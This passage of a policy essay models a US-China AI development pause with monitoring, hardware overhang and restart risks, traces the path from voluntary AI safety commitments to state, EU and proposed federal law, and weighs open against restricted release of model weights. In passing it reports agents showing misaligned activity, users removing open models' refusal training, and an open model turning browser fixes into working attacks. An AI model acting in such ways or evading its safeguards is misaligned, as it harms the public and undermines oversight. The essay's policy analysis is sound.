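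The leader has to discover the cheating and restart within that time, its response window. Inspections make discovery more likely but cost money. In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from a joint pause, 1.0 from an open race and 3.2 from cheating if the other doesn't respond. If the other country discovers the cheating in time, it restarts and both return to an open race. Cheating is no better than a joint pause once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32%, because its expected payoff is then 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5.

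Let $m$ be the rate at which inspectors discover cheating, per month, and $w$ the response window in months. The chance of timely discovery is $1-e^{-mw}$, so deterrence requires $m$ to be at least $0.383/w$. Monitoring costs each country $27m$, and no country will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from a joint pause over a race. An agreement is therefore possible only if

$$27\times\frac{0.383}{w}\le 1.5,\quad\text{that is, if}\quad w\ge 6.89$$

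| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring | Below the gain of 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | No |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but neither country would pay for them. In the table, the leader can restart immediately. If restarting takes one month, the agreement lasts only until month 14.8, and if it takes two, until month 10.9.

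The agreement lasts until month 25.5 if both countries also commit to the same amount of safety research and inspectors can verify it. A joint pause is then safer, so each country gains more from it and has less reason to cheat. Gan calculates this date by taking a 32% fall in risk from a simulation and applying it to an assumed risk of 10%, so the date only illustrates the size of the effect.

Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8. The model doesn't apply to a 36-month pause beyond that point, because the scheduled restart would come before a cheating follower could catch up. Doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start.

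Even a successful agreement of this kind offers limited protection. With the monitoring, a follower would do worse on average by cheating than by complying, but if it cheated, it would have a 68% chance of catching up before the leader found out. The five-year pause that the AI Futures Project's Plan A proposes for the United States and China, from 2035 to 2040, would need much better terms than those in Gan's main example.

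### How much the dates depend on the assumptions

Gan assigns values to survival and strategic control without evidence, and also invents the cost of monitoring. The six-month doubling time has some support. Gan's paper on risk ceilings cites a 2022 study by Sevilla and colleagues, which found that the computing power used to train machine learning models had doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. But a country's total stock of chips may grow at a different rate from the computing power in its training runs.

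The growth rate of computing power strongly affects how long cooperation can last. If computing power doubles every three months, the last date for cooperation in the main example moves from month 18.9 to month 10.9. Gan also gives a formula for two equally advanced countries, assuming that cheating succeeds only if it opens a lead worth 12 months of full-speed progress. Under that formula, cooperation lasts until month 12.4 if computing power doubles every six months, and would last until about month 22 if it doubled once a year and the other inputs stayed the same.

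Cheating may also be worth less than assumed in the example. A follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the halted leader, but if the leader restarts on schedule, it still finishes first, in month 39.6. So the follower benefits only if a temporary lead is valuable, for example because the follower can use its stronger AI before either side finishes.

The threat to restart must also be believable. The agreement example uses a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race, half the 80% in Gan's simulated scenario. At 80%, a leader that discovered cheating early on would rather stay paused than join a race that would probably end in disaster. The follower knows this, so monitoring can't deter it, however thorough. After 6.1 months, safety research has made a race safe enough for the threat to work, but cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4. A government that is convinced a race would end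 in catastrophe may therefore find a pause harder to enforce than one that thinks the risk is lower.

### America's advantage in computing power

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States has a large enough lead over China to slow its frontier research while it continues to deploy AI. Its lead in research is only a few months, but it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, which Parrack considers a lead of several years. Other estimates of the computing gap are similar. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77% of computing capacity and China 12%, a ratio of more than six to one, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the ratio at ten to one and growing.

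A leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, which may make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. It could therefore match the Chinese developer's speed with a fraction of its chips and use the rest for safety and security.

Even if American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China. If China put half its computing power into research and the United States used the same amount for research, the United States would have 17 times as much left for other uses as China.

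A developer that slows down may not lose much speed overall. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and that the company has notified more than 100 organisations about misaligned activity by its agents. A more careful developer might avoid such setbacks. It would also have time to protect its models from theft, which could otherwise let a rival close most of the gap overnight. In Gan's model, halving diffusion adds 2.9 months to the follower's catch-up time, while halving the growth of its research capacity adds only 1.3, which supports the emphasis on security.

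One of the three objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its computing power when American companies cannot. This is a serious problem for the argument about research speed, because the American company's 3.5-fold advantage is over a single Chinese developer. Four developers of that size would together have more computing power than the American company.

Another objection is that export controls on chips might fail. Anthropic describes a scenario for 2028 in which Chinese companies catch up because the United States leaves gaps in its controls. China would find it harder to replace imported chips with its own than to exploit those gaps. According to AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC is still far behind, and the most advanced production depends on machines that only one company, in the Netherlands, has managed to make.

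The third objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. In Gan's model, a leader that does just enough research to stay ahead has no time to respond if it has underestimated its rival.

An advantage of nine to one may be enough for America to slow down alone but too small to sustain a long joint pause. The follower in Gan's main example does its own research 13% as fast as the leader, as if it had 1.7% of the leader's computing power, a disadvantage of almost 60 to one. Under the same rule for research speed, a follower with a ninth of the computing power would work about a third as fast as the leader. Gan gives last dates for cooperation at speeds on either side of that: month 8 if the follower works 27% as fast and month 2.5 if it works 42% as fast. Cheaper monitoring would make both dates later.

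### What a year of delay can buy

If a rival needs a year to catch up, a government can delay development by about a year without falling behind. In the paper on risk ceilings, Gan works out whether a government can promise to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling without delaying any stage of development by more than 12 months.

The ceiling in this scenario is a little under 5% a month for the whole industry. At full speed, the industry would exceed it from month 13. Without any safety research, the final model alone would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers have to halve the danger almost six times. With every chip working on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. The government has 30 months, which is the 18 that development takes at full speed plus the 12 of permitted delay.

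That leaves some room for safety research to be less productive than Gan assumes. But if it is less than 57% as productive, no rule can meet both promises, and the government has to accept more danger or more delay.

Gan also describes a plan that works if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. For a year, developers use all their chips for safety research. Computing power quadruples in that time, so they can then follow their original development schedule with an eighth of their chips instead of half, and keep the rest on safety. At 69% productivity, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% for full-speed development at the assumed productivity.

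The drawback is that customers get nothing until month 30. Over five years, the delay reduces the value of AI services by only 13%, because services are worth much more in the later years. But a company with commitments like Anthropic's could not survive two and a half years without revenue unless someone else paid its bills.

If safety research is as productive as assumed, developers can learn for 7.5 months and then serve customers during the rest of development. About half the value of services is still lost over the first two years, but only 4.1% over five. Better evidence about that productivity would therefore help a government decide how long to pause and how much business to give up.

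### Hardware overhang

The plan above depends on developers using only an eighth of their chips for capability research when they restart. If they return to using half, progress will be much faster than before the pause. Computing power that accumulates during a pause is called a hardware overhang.

Suppose the pause begins when AI has just automated machine learning engineering, and lasts $d$ months. If $T$ is the total time to the final stage, including the pause, Gan's equations give

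$$2^{T/12}=2^{18/12}+2^{d/12}-1$$

A one-year pause then leads to the results below. The last two rows apply if the stock of chips stays fixed during the pause and resumes its usual growth afterwards.

| Pause | Stock of chips during the pause | Development time after restarting | Delay to the final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Grows | 18 months | None |
| 12 months | Grows | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
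| 24 months | Grows | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 12 months | Fixed | 18 months | 12 months |
| 24 months | Fixed | 18 months | 24 months |

If the stock of chips keeps growing during a one-year pause, developers make up more than half of the delay after they restart. They make up less of it if they must hold back when they resume, or if investors stop buying chips because they expect fewer new models.

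Faster progress after a pause does not necessarily increase the risk. Gan distinguishes the danger of using a risky model, which grows with time, from the danger of each step to a stronger model. Developers who move quickly after a pause spend less time with each risky model. In the scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises it, because the model in use during the pause is already too dangerous.

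This result assumes that a step to a stronger model is equally dangerous whether it takes a week or a year. People who worry about an overhang would probably disagree, since a quick step gives researchers less time to notice that something has gone wrong. Gan acknowledges that catching up after a pause could add risk if danger rises more than proportionally with speed.

A pause that also stops the growth in chips avoids the jump but gives up any safety benefit from faster progress afterwards. In Gan's model, it also keeps the response window from shrinking, so a joint pause could last longer. However, it would impose losses on chipmakers and companies that need more capacity to serve customers.

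Researchers could find better methods even with a fixed stock of chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that caps on computing power alone are unlikely to slow the development of better algorithms dramatically. Much stricter caps, at a tenth to a hundredth of the computing power developers used to train frontier models in 2025, might do so. Some overhang could therefore build up as better algorithms, which developers would apply as soon as the pause ended.

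*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives computing power a larger role, because researchers need it for the experiments that produce new methods. In its illustrative forecast, AI that can do month-long software tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029 if computing power grows more slowly. These dates are now unreliable, because AI has since progressed faster than many people expected in 2025 and the forecast rules out a rapid acceleration driven by AI research itself. But if experiments limit how fast researchers find new methods, a pause that includes chips would leave less of an overhang of either kind.

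### Would development restart?

Some people worry that development would take a very long time to restart after a pause. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, argues that AI advances only because chips improve and investment grows. Investment depends on momentum, and investors are easily frightened, as they showed during the recent uncertainty over Nvidia's management. Once the momentum is gone, such sums would be hard to raise again. On this view, a pause "probably equals an AI winter", a long period with little funding or progress.

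Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks an extremely long stop is unlikely because people will not forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She finds it odd to accept a huge danger now because future generations might fail to make a choice that seems obvious today. She also thinks regulating too little would do far more harm than regulating too much.

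The two views are partly compatible. Investors could abandon AI for ten years, as wolajacy fears, and return later, as Grace expects. If chips keep improving, repeating an old training run gets cheaper, so a restart would eventually need much less investment. Cheaper training would make permanent stagnation less likely but a ban harder to enforce, and a later restart would not help people who could have benefited from AI in the meantime.

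Research on recombinant DNA resumed quickly after its moratorium, while the planting of genetically modified crops in Europe never recovered. AI development would have an advantage over the crops in restarting after a pause, because many people already use AI and companies would still be selling existing models. But voters might grow used to a ban on further development and not want it lifted.

How much this matters depends on the chance of permanent stagnation, $q$, and on how bad it would be compared with a catastrophe, $s$. Leaving aside other costs, a pause that lowers the chance of catastrophe by $\Delta p$ is worthwhile if

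$$\Delta p>qs$$

Suppose a pause lowers the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, and permanent stagnation would be half as bad as a catastrophe. The pause is worthwhile if the chance that it leads to permanent stagnation is below 20%. Someone could agree with wolajacy that never developing superintelligence would be a terrible loss and still support the pause, if they shared Grace's view that this outcome is unlikely.

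A large hardware overhang and a long AI winter are unlikely to follow from the same pause. An overhang builds up only if companies keep buying chips, and if they do, they will have the means and a strong financial reason to restart. An AI winter is more likely if investment collapses, in which case fewer chips accumulate. Which danger is greater depends largely on whether sales of existing models can pay for new data centres. A rule that stopped chip growth would reduce the overhang but make it harder to rebuild the industry afterwards.

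A fixed end date could make a pause easier to maintain and to end. In Gan's scenario, a follower that cheats during a pause of less than 12 months cannot catch up before the leader restarts, even if nobody discovers the cheating. Investors would also have a reason to keep funding staff and equipment. But they would have to believe the pause would end on time, and several earlier moratoria lasted much longer than announced.

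## From voluntary commitments to binding law

A pause that covers every developer in a country needs a law, and so does any milder safety rule that some company would rather ignore. The United States has so far relied mainly on promises. In early December 2026, the six companies that signed the White House accord set their first deadlines under it. Each agreed to hire an external safety auditor by the end of the month, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. If Congress later makes audits compulsory, auditors will already be at work. But Congress may also conclude that the companies are already handling the problem and pass no law.

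### Why companies volunteer

Economists have studied this problem mostly in environmental policy. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled companies that agree to pollute less because they expect legislation if they refuse. Segerson and Wu (2006) explain that the regulator and the company bargain over the size of the cut. Both can gain, because an agreement gives the company more flexibility and costs less to administer. But the company will not spend more on an agreement than it expects to lose from legislation. If a law would cost it $100 million and has a 40% chance of passing, the company will spend up to $40 million on an agreement that replaces the law, but only up to $10 million if the chance is 10%.

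John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett examined in 2000 how companies can use voluntary measures to keep a law from passing. In their model, people who want a law have to organise and campaign for it, which is expensive. Companies can clean up just enough that a campaign no longer seems worthwhile. Under some conditions everyone gains, because nobody has to pay for a political fight.

The two effects can occur together. Let $L$ be the cost of complying with a law and $v$ the cost of voluntary measures. A share $s$ of the voluntary spending goes on things the law would also require. If volunteering changes the chance of a law from $p_0$ to $p_1$, it saves the company money when

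$$v+p_1(L-sv)<p_0L$$

Suppose the law would cost a company $100 million and has a 40% chance of passing, and the company spends $20 million on voluntary measures, three quarters of which would count towards compliance. If the law passes, complying costs a further $85 million instead of $100 million, so the transfer cost is negative. But the company saves money on average only if the measures lower the chance of a law below about 24%. A company that cares only about the cost of regulation therefore has no reason to volunteer unless it expects to make the law less likely.

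Companies also join voluntary schemes for other reasons, such as the recruiting advantage Amodei describes, so joining one does not prove that a company wants to avoid a law.

Governments and companies sometimes make voluntary agreements when no law is coming. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon 2000) describes these agreements as weak tools that governments may use when political opposition has blocked stronger ones. Companies may be behind that opposition. In the model in *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant 2003), the chance of a law depends on a lobbying contest. *Environmental Regulation through Voluntary Agreements* (Hansen 1997) argues that an agreement can also raise companies' costs and leave society worse off.

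### The chemical industry's voluntary code

Jennifer Nash found that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that people distrust or consider unsafe. The American chemical industry was one of them. After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the Chemical Manufacturers Association created a programme called Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

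Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but it did not require companies to cut pollution by any specific amount. Members assessed their own progress once a year, and no outside party had to verify the assessments. When King and Lenox (2000) examined the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

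They used official reports of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. For every plant, they predicted emissions from its size and type of production, then compared the prediction with what the plant reported. Large, well-known companies were more likely to belong to the programme, and so were companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business.

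Members then improved more slowly than non-members. This difference disappeared when King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies, but that test was weak because most members had joined at the start. They were therefore more confident that the programme had not helped than that it had done harm. Members may also have reported their emissions more thoroughly, which would have made them look dirtier in 1990.

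The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990 non-members improved faster than before, while members did not. One possible reason is that the programme shifted public attention from members to non-members.

King and Lenox contrast this with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear companies inspect one another. An earlier study had judged the institute highly successful. It had few members, they competed little, and a government regulator backed it. The institute twice gave the regulator its assessment of a company, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The White House accord also has few members, but they compete fiercely and no regulator can punish one that breaks its commitments.

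### How a voluntary code became law

Chemical companies later took part in a scheme that did become law. After the attacks of September 2001, their association added a security programme to Responsible Care. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that the programme was mandatory for members and included third-party checks. In July 2002 a Senate committee unanimously approved a stricter federal bill, but the industry lobbied against it and it never became law.

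In 2006 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to regulate high-risk chemical plants, whether or not their owners belonged to the association. The law let the department accept security programmes designed by private organisations, so members could reuse some of their earlier work. By then the association supported a federal law that would also bind its members' competitors. Voluntary security may have helped to delay the law by four years and then made it easier to introduce. It may also be one reason the law did not let the government require safer chemicals or processes.

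### From AI promises to legal duties

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test their models before release, protect unreleased weights and report publicly on what their models could do. Eight more soon made similar promises, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*. Jennifer Wang and colleagues later scored 16 companies on how well they kept these promises. The average score was 52% overall but only 17% for protecting weights. The scores were based on public information, so a company that protected its weights without saying so would have scored badly.

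At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Each framework would set out the level of risk the company considered intolerable and what it would do to stay below it. Some missed the February 2025 deadline.

California turned part of this promise into law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements but allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

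The European Union worked in the opposite order. It adopted the AI Act in 2024, and independent experts then wrote a code of practice that explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but Meta, which refused to sign, still has to obey the Act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these developers' duties under the Act with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

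| Practice | Voluntary promise | Where it is now a legal duty |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Seoul, 2024 | California, and New York from 2027 |
| Reporting on a model's uses and risks | White House, 2023 | California and the EU |
| Testing the most capable models | White House, 2023 | EU |
| Protecting model weights | White House, 2023 | EU |
| Sharing information about risks and incidents | White House, 2023 | California and the EU, and New York from 2027 |
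| Hiring an external auditor | White House accord, 2026 | Not yet a general duty in the United States |

AI companies' voluntary commitments have not prevented all legislation, and companies that kept them had less to do to comply with the laws that followed. California's law took effect only three months after the governor signed it, probably because it mainly required companies to publish and follow documents that many of them already had.

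But the law may have been easy to pass for the same reason. A year earlier, the governor had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, that would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Nobody can tell whether California would have passed a stronger law if the companies had promised nothing.

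In 2022 Auld, Casovan and colleagues described three ways private groups approach AI rules: fending off state regulation, pushing the state towards rules they like, or setting an example that changes what people expect. Auld and colleagues thought pushing the state was the most common approach at the time, and that it could give early standards a lasting advantage. They also expected dramatic events to disrupt this pattern.

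### The accord and the bills before Congress

The White House accord followed a series of such events. Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the country would stick to self-regulation, while Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was considering whether to make the commitments binding. The signatories disagreed with some of their supporters about what the accord meant. Amodei called it only "a start", Basu reports, whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility.

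Besides hiring an auditor, each company has until 31 December to form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. It has another month to adopt minimum standards for those controls, and should aim to have an independent board committee review them by then. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The accord cannot explain why Congress had not already acted. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported twelve days before the signing that none of the 11 bills had reached the floor of the House. This looks more like Lyon's case, in which a government accepts promises because it cannot get a law passed. The accord also did not stop legislators from writing stronger bills, and Hashim and colleagues describe three serious ones that were under consideration by early December.

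| Bill | Who would test the models | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before each release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Limits on how fast capabilities grow, and liability for unintended actions against third parties |

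The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The choice of bill would determine how much of the companies' voluntary work carries over. An auditor hired under the accord might qualify as an independent tester under the FRONTIER or MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI Act would make more of the voluntary work redundant, because the government would do the testing itself.

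The elections of November 2026 improved the bills' prospects. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and their Senate leader's spokesperson has promised to make AI a top priority. President Trump could still veto a bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override him. Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) includes two academics who disagree about whether Congress could reach that majority. Steven Cohen considers a bipartisan approach unlikely, while Shobita Parthasarathy thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing and may cooperate.

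### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they start to train a frontier model or use a new one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed organisations would test every frontier model, and the government could block its release, its training or its internal use.
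- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A speed limit, such as a waiting period, would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement.
- The law would also moderate the pace of AI progress across the industry.

Amodei wants officials to follow a defined procedure when they block models, so that they cannot make arbitrary or secret decisions. Anthropic has already taken some such steps voluntarily, but he argues that only a law can bind everyone, and that one company that didn't take these steps could endanger the public even if most others were careful.

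*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Some critics distrust Amodei himself. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a response to his previous essay, argues that he supports only regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage. A company that already meets a standard does gain when its rivals have to meet it too, as the chemical association's members did. Legislators therefore have reason to examine a proposal closely, but a rule that helps its sponsor can still be a good one.

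Karpf's objection to voluntary monitoring is harder to answer. Amodei cited bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees, as a precedent. Karpf replies that the supervisors are there only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without that power, he expects outside evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

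### Federal law against state law

Companies have often argued that one federal rule would be cheaper to follow than fifty different state laws. A developer that has set up its reporting to meet California's 15-day deadline, for example, will have to adapt it to New York's 72-hour one. But if Congress overrides state laws with a weaker federal one, companies could drop precautions they now have to take.

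In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for a federal framework that would override state laws that conflict with it. The White House (2026) then published a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which was still a proposal in July 2026.

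Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a compromise that Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte drafted in June. By December, Trahan's FRONTIER Act and the two other bills all left stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs describing the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling". In a September letter, a coalition of advocacy groups that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) had asked senators to leave stronger state laws in place.

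The timing of a federal override of state law matters as much as how long it lasts. If a federal law cancelled state duties at signing but its own duties began 18 months later, companies would have fewer obligations during those 18 months than they do now.

### What the switch costs

The transfer cost of compliance covers only the cost of redoing work, not the ordinary price of tests and audits. A company might have to repeat its risk assessments in the regulator's format, replace an auditor that the government will not license, or rebuild a reporting system.

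Expert staff have become more expensive while governments relied on promises. Karpf keeps seeing advertisements for entry-level jobs at Anthropic that pay around $400,000 a year, about twice what most American civil servants can earn under the general pay scale. He expects poorly paid evaluators to apply for jobs at the companies they monitor. Paying 200 evaluators $400,000 each would cost $80 million a year, about what Anthropic spent on computing for research and development every day and a half in the first half of 2026. The obstacle to matching these salaries is more likely to be the government's pay rules than its budget.

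Lost time may be the largest transfer cost. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in June 2027, most of its measures would start in December 2028. The government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately after passage, but it might not yet have the evaluators to tell it when to do so. In Europe, the Commission could not enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models until two years after the Act entered into force. Voluntary work can shorten such delays only if it produces something the law can use. A published framework helped California, but a regulator that needs its own testing staff still has to hire them.

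Lawsuits and lobbying also make it harder to move to binding law, and the industry has far more to spend on both than in 2023. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026. A lawsuit could also delay a law after Congress passes it, leaving companies to decide whether to prepare for rules that a judge might strike down.

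### Returning to voluntary rules

The United States has already switched in the opposite direction once. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to require developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and share safety test results. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. A new order three days later turned federal policy towards private research and development (GovCIO Media, *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*). The action plan released in July focused on deregulation, building permits, government purchasing and export controls (Skadden, *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, 2025).

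The revocation itself took little work or money. One signature was enough because Congress had never voted on the order. The Commerce Department had proposed a detailed reporting rule in 2024 but had not made it final, so companies had built little that they now had to scrap. The order had also lasted less than 15 months, too short a time to gain many of the defenders that protect older policies.

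The government also kept part of what it would need to switch back. The Trump administration kept the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up to test models, but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The SAFE AI Act would let that centre require limits on the growth of capabilities. If Trump had closed it, Congress would now have to plan for a new agency as well as a new law.

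A law is harder to repeal than an executive order, but it can still lapse. The chemical security rules had an expiry date, and in July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend them. One senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the government lost its power to inspect the plants. The chemical association had wanted the rules to continue. Its members had already paid for their security measures, and without the rules a less careful competitor could save money by skipping such measures.

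Federal deregulation may also leave companies that prefer voluntary rules with more laws to follow. California's governor signed SB 53 eight months after Trump revoked the Biden order, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act less than three months after that. Both states might have acted anyway, but the companies went from one federal reporting duty to separate duties in two states.

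## From open to restricted release of models

A developer that has published a model's weights cannot take them back, whereas a legislature can repeal a law and a company that has paused training can restart it. Moving from restricted to open release is easy. OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 because it feared misuse, then published the weights that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

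In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes what a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, repair safeguards when someone gets around them, ban users and withdraw the model, but it permanently loses these abilities once it publishes the weights. Users can often also undo the training that makes an open model refuse harmful requests. A developer that starts with restricted release can therefore still choose whether to publish, an option that an open developer no longer has, but waiting has quasi-option value only if the developer learns something in the meantime.

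### What a later restriction can still reach

A developer or government that changes its mind about open release can no longer restrict the files already published. The easiest thing to restrict instead is the next model, because the developer can keep its weights private.

Restrictions can also target hosting companies, since the largest open models are too big for most customers to run themselves and many pay a company to do it. A government can order these companies to stop, and the developer may also have some control over them. According to TechInformed, the licence for Moonshot's Kimi K3 requires certain hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Companies that use the model only internally are exempt from that condition.

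A government can also regulate large clusters of chips. The successor model's download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill 15 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, or eight chips if compressed to half a byte per parameter. Cloud companies could check who rents such a cluster, but a buyer with 15 chips in a private building would be hard to find. This control also weakens over time. The research group Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year (*Open-weight models*).

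| Target | What a later restriction can do | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The next model | Keep the weights private | Everything that published models can already do |
| Download sites | Remove the files | Copies on private machines and foreign sites |
| Hosting companies | Stop them from offering the model | Organisations that run it themselves |
| Large clusters | Make the biggest models harder to run or retrain | Small clusters and later, smaller models |
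| Modified versions | Remove those that someone reports | Versions that people share privately |

The Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.3 as an open model in August 2026. Epoch AI's researchers used it to study security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned these fixes into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Even if Zhipu kept every future model private, anyone with a copy of GLM-5.3 could still do the same.

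But browser makers can respond by delivering fixes faster. An irreversible release does not always cause irreversible harm, because people can sometimes protect themselves against what the model can do. The transfer cost should include the expense of doing this in a hurry, since an earlier restriction would have given them more time.

### How far open models trail the frontier

The length of that preparation time depends on the gap between closed and open models. Suppose a dangerous skill first appears in a closed model, and open models acquire it $g$ months later. If a restriction takes $\ell$ months to come into force, the latest useful date for the decision, counted in months from the skill's first appearance, is

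$$t^*=g-\ell$$

If the result is negative, legislators have to decide before anyone has seen the skill.

Estimates of $g$ vary with the method. Raschka counts the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first matched or beat an open model's score on a common index to when the open model's weights were released. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. The 93 days he gives for 3 December are the same gap measured 29 days later, since an open model falls further behind every day until a better one replaces it. The gap at release has not steadily closed. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and 95 days for Kimi K3 in July 2026.

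Epoch AI instead averages the gap over time. For each day from January to late May 2026, its researchers compared the best open model with the record of the best closed ones and found an average gap of four months. They counted an open model as having caught up if it was not clearly worse, given the uncertainty in the scores. If it must score higher, the gap grows to six months. An earlier study by the group found a gap of three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

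These figures probably understate the real gap. Epoch AI notes that closed developers don't always release their best models, and that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones.

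Estimates of hacking ability are the most relevant to a decision about dangerous skills. AISI found that open models released in the first half of 2026 were 4 to 7 months behind closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models from most of 2025. In October, Barry estimated that GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). AISI and Barry used different tests, so the later figure does not show that the gap has grown again.

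The table applies the formula to two kinds of law. California's SB 53 took three months to come into force, while most of the proposed SAFE AI Act would take 18 months.

| Estimate of the gap | Length | Latest decision if the law takes 3 months | Latest decision if it takes 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | 2.1 months | 0.9 months before the skill appears | 15.9 months before |
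| Epoch AI, average for general ability | 4 months | 1 month after | 14 months before |
| Barry, hacking | 6.5 months | 3.5 months after | 11.5 months before |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 9 months | 6 months after | 9 months before |

A law that takes 18 months to pass comes too late on every estimate unless legislators act on a forecast. Even a law passed in three months helps only if it covers whichever developer is about to publish.

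A short gap also reduces what one company gains by closing its own model. If rivals publish an equally capable model four months later, the company has delayed misuse by four months at most. That delay can still be worth a lot if defenders use the time.

### Who uses open models

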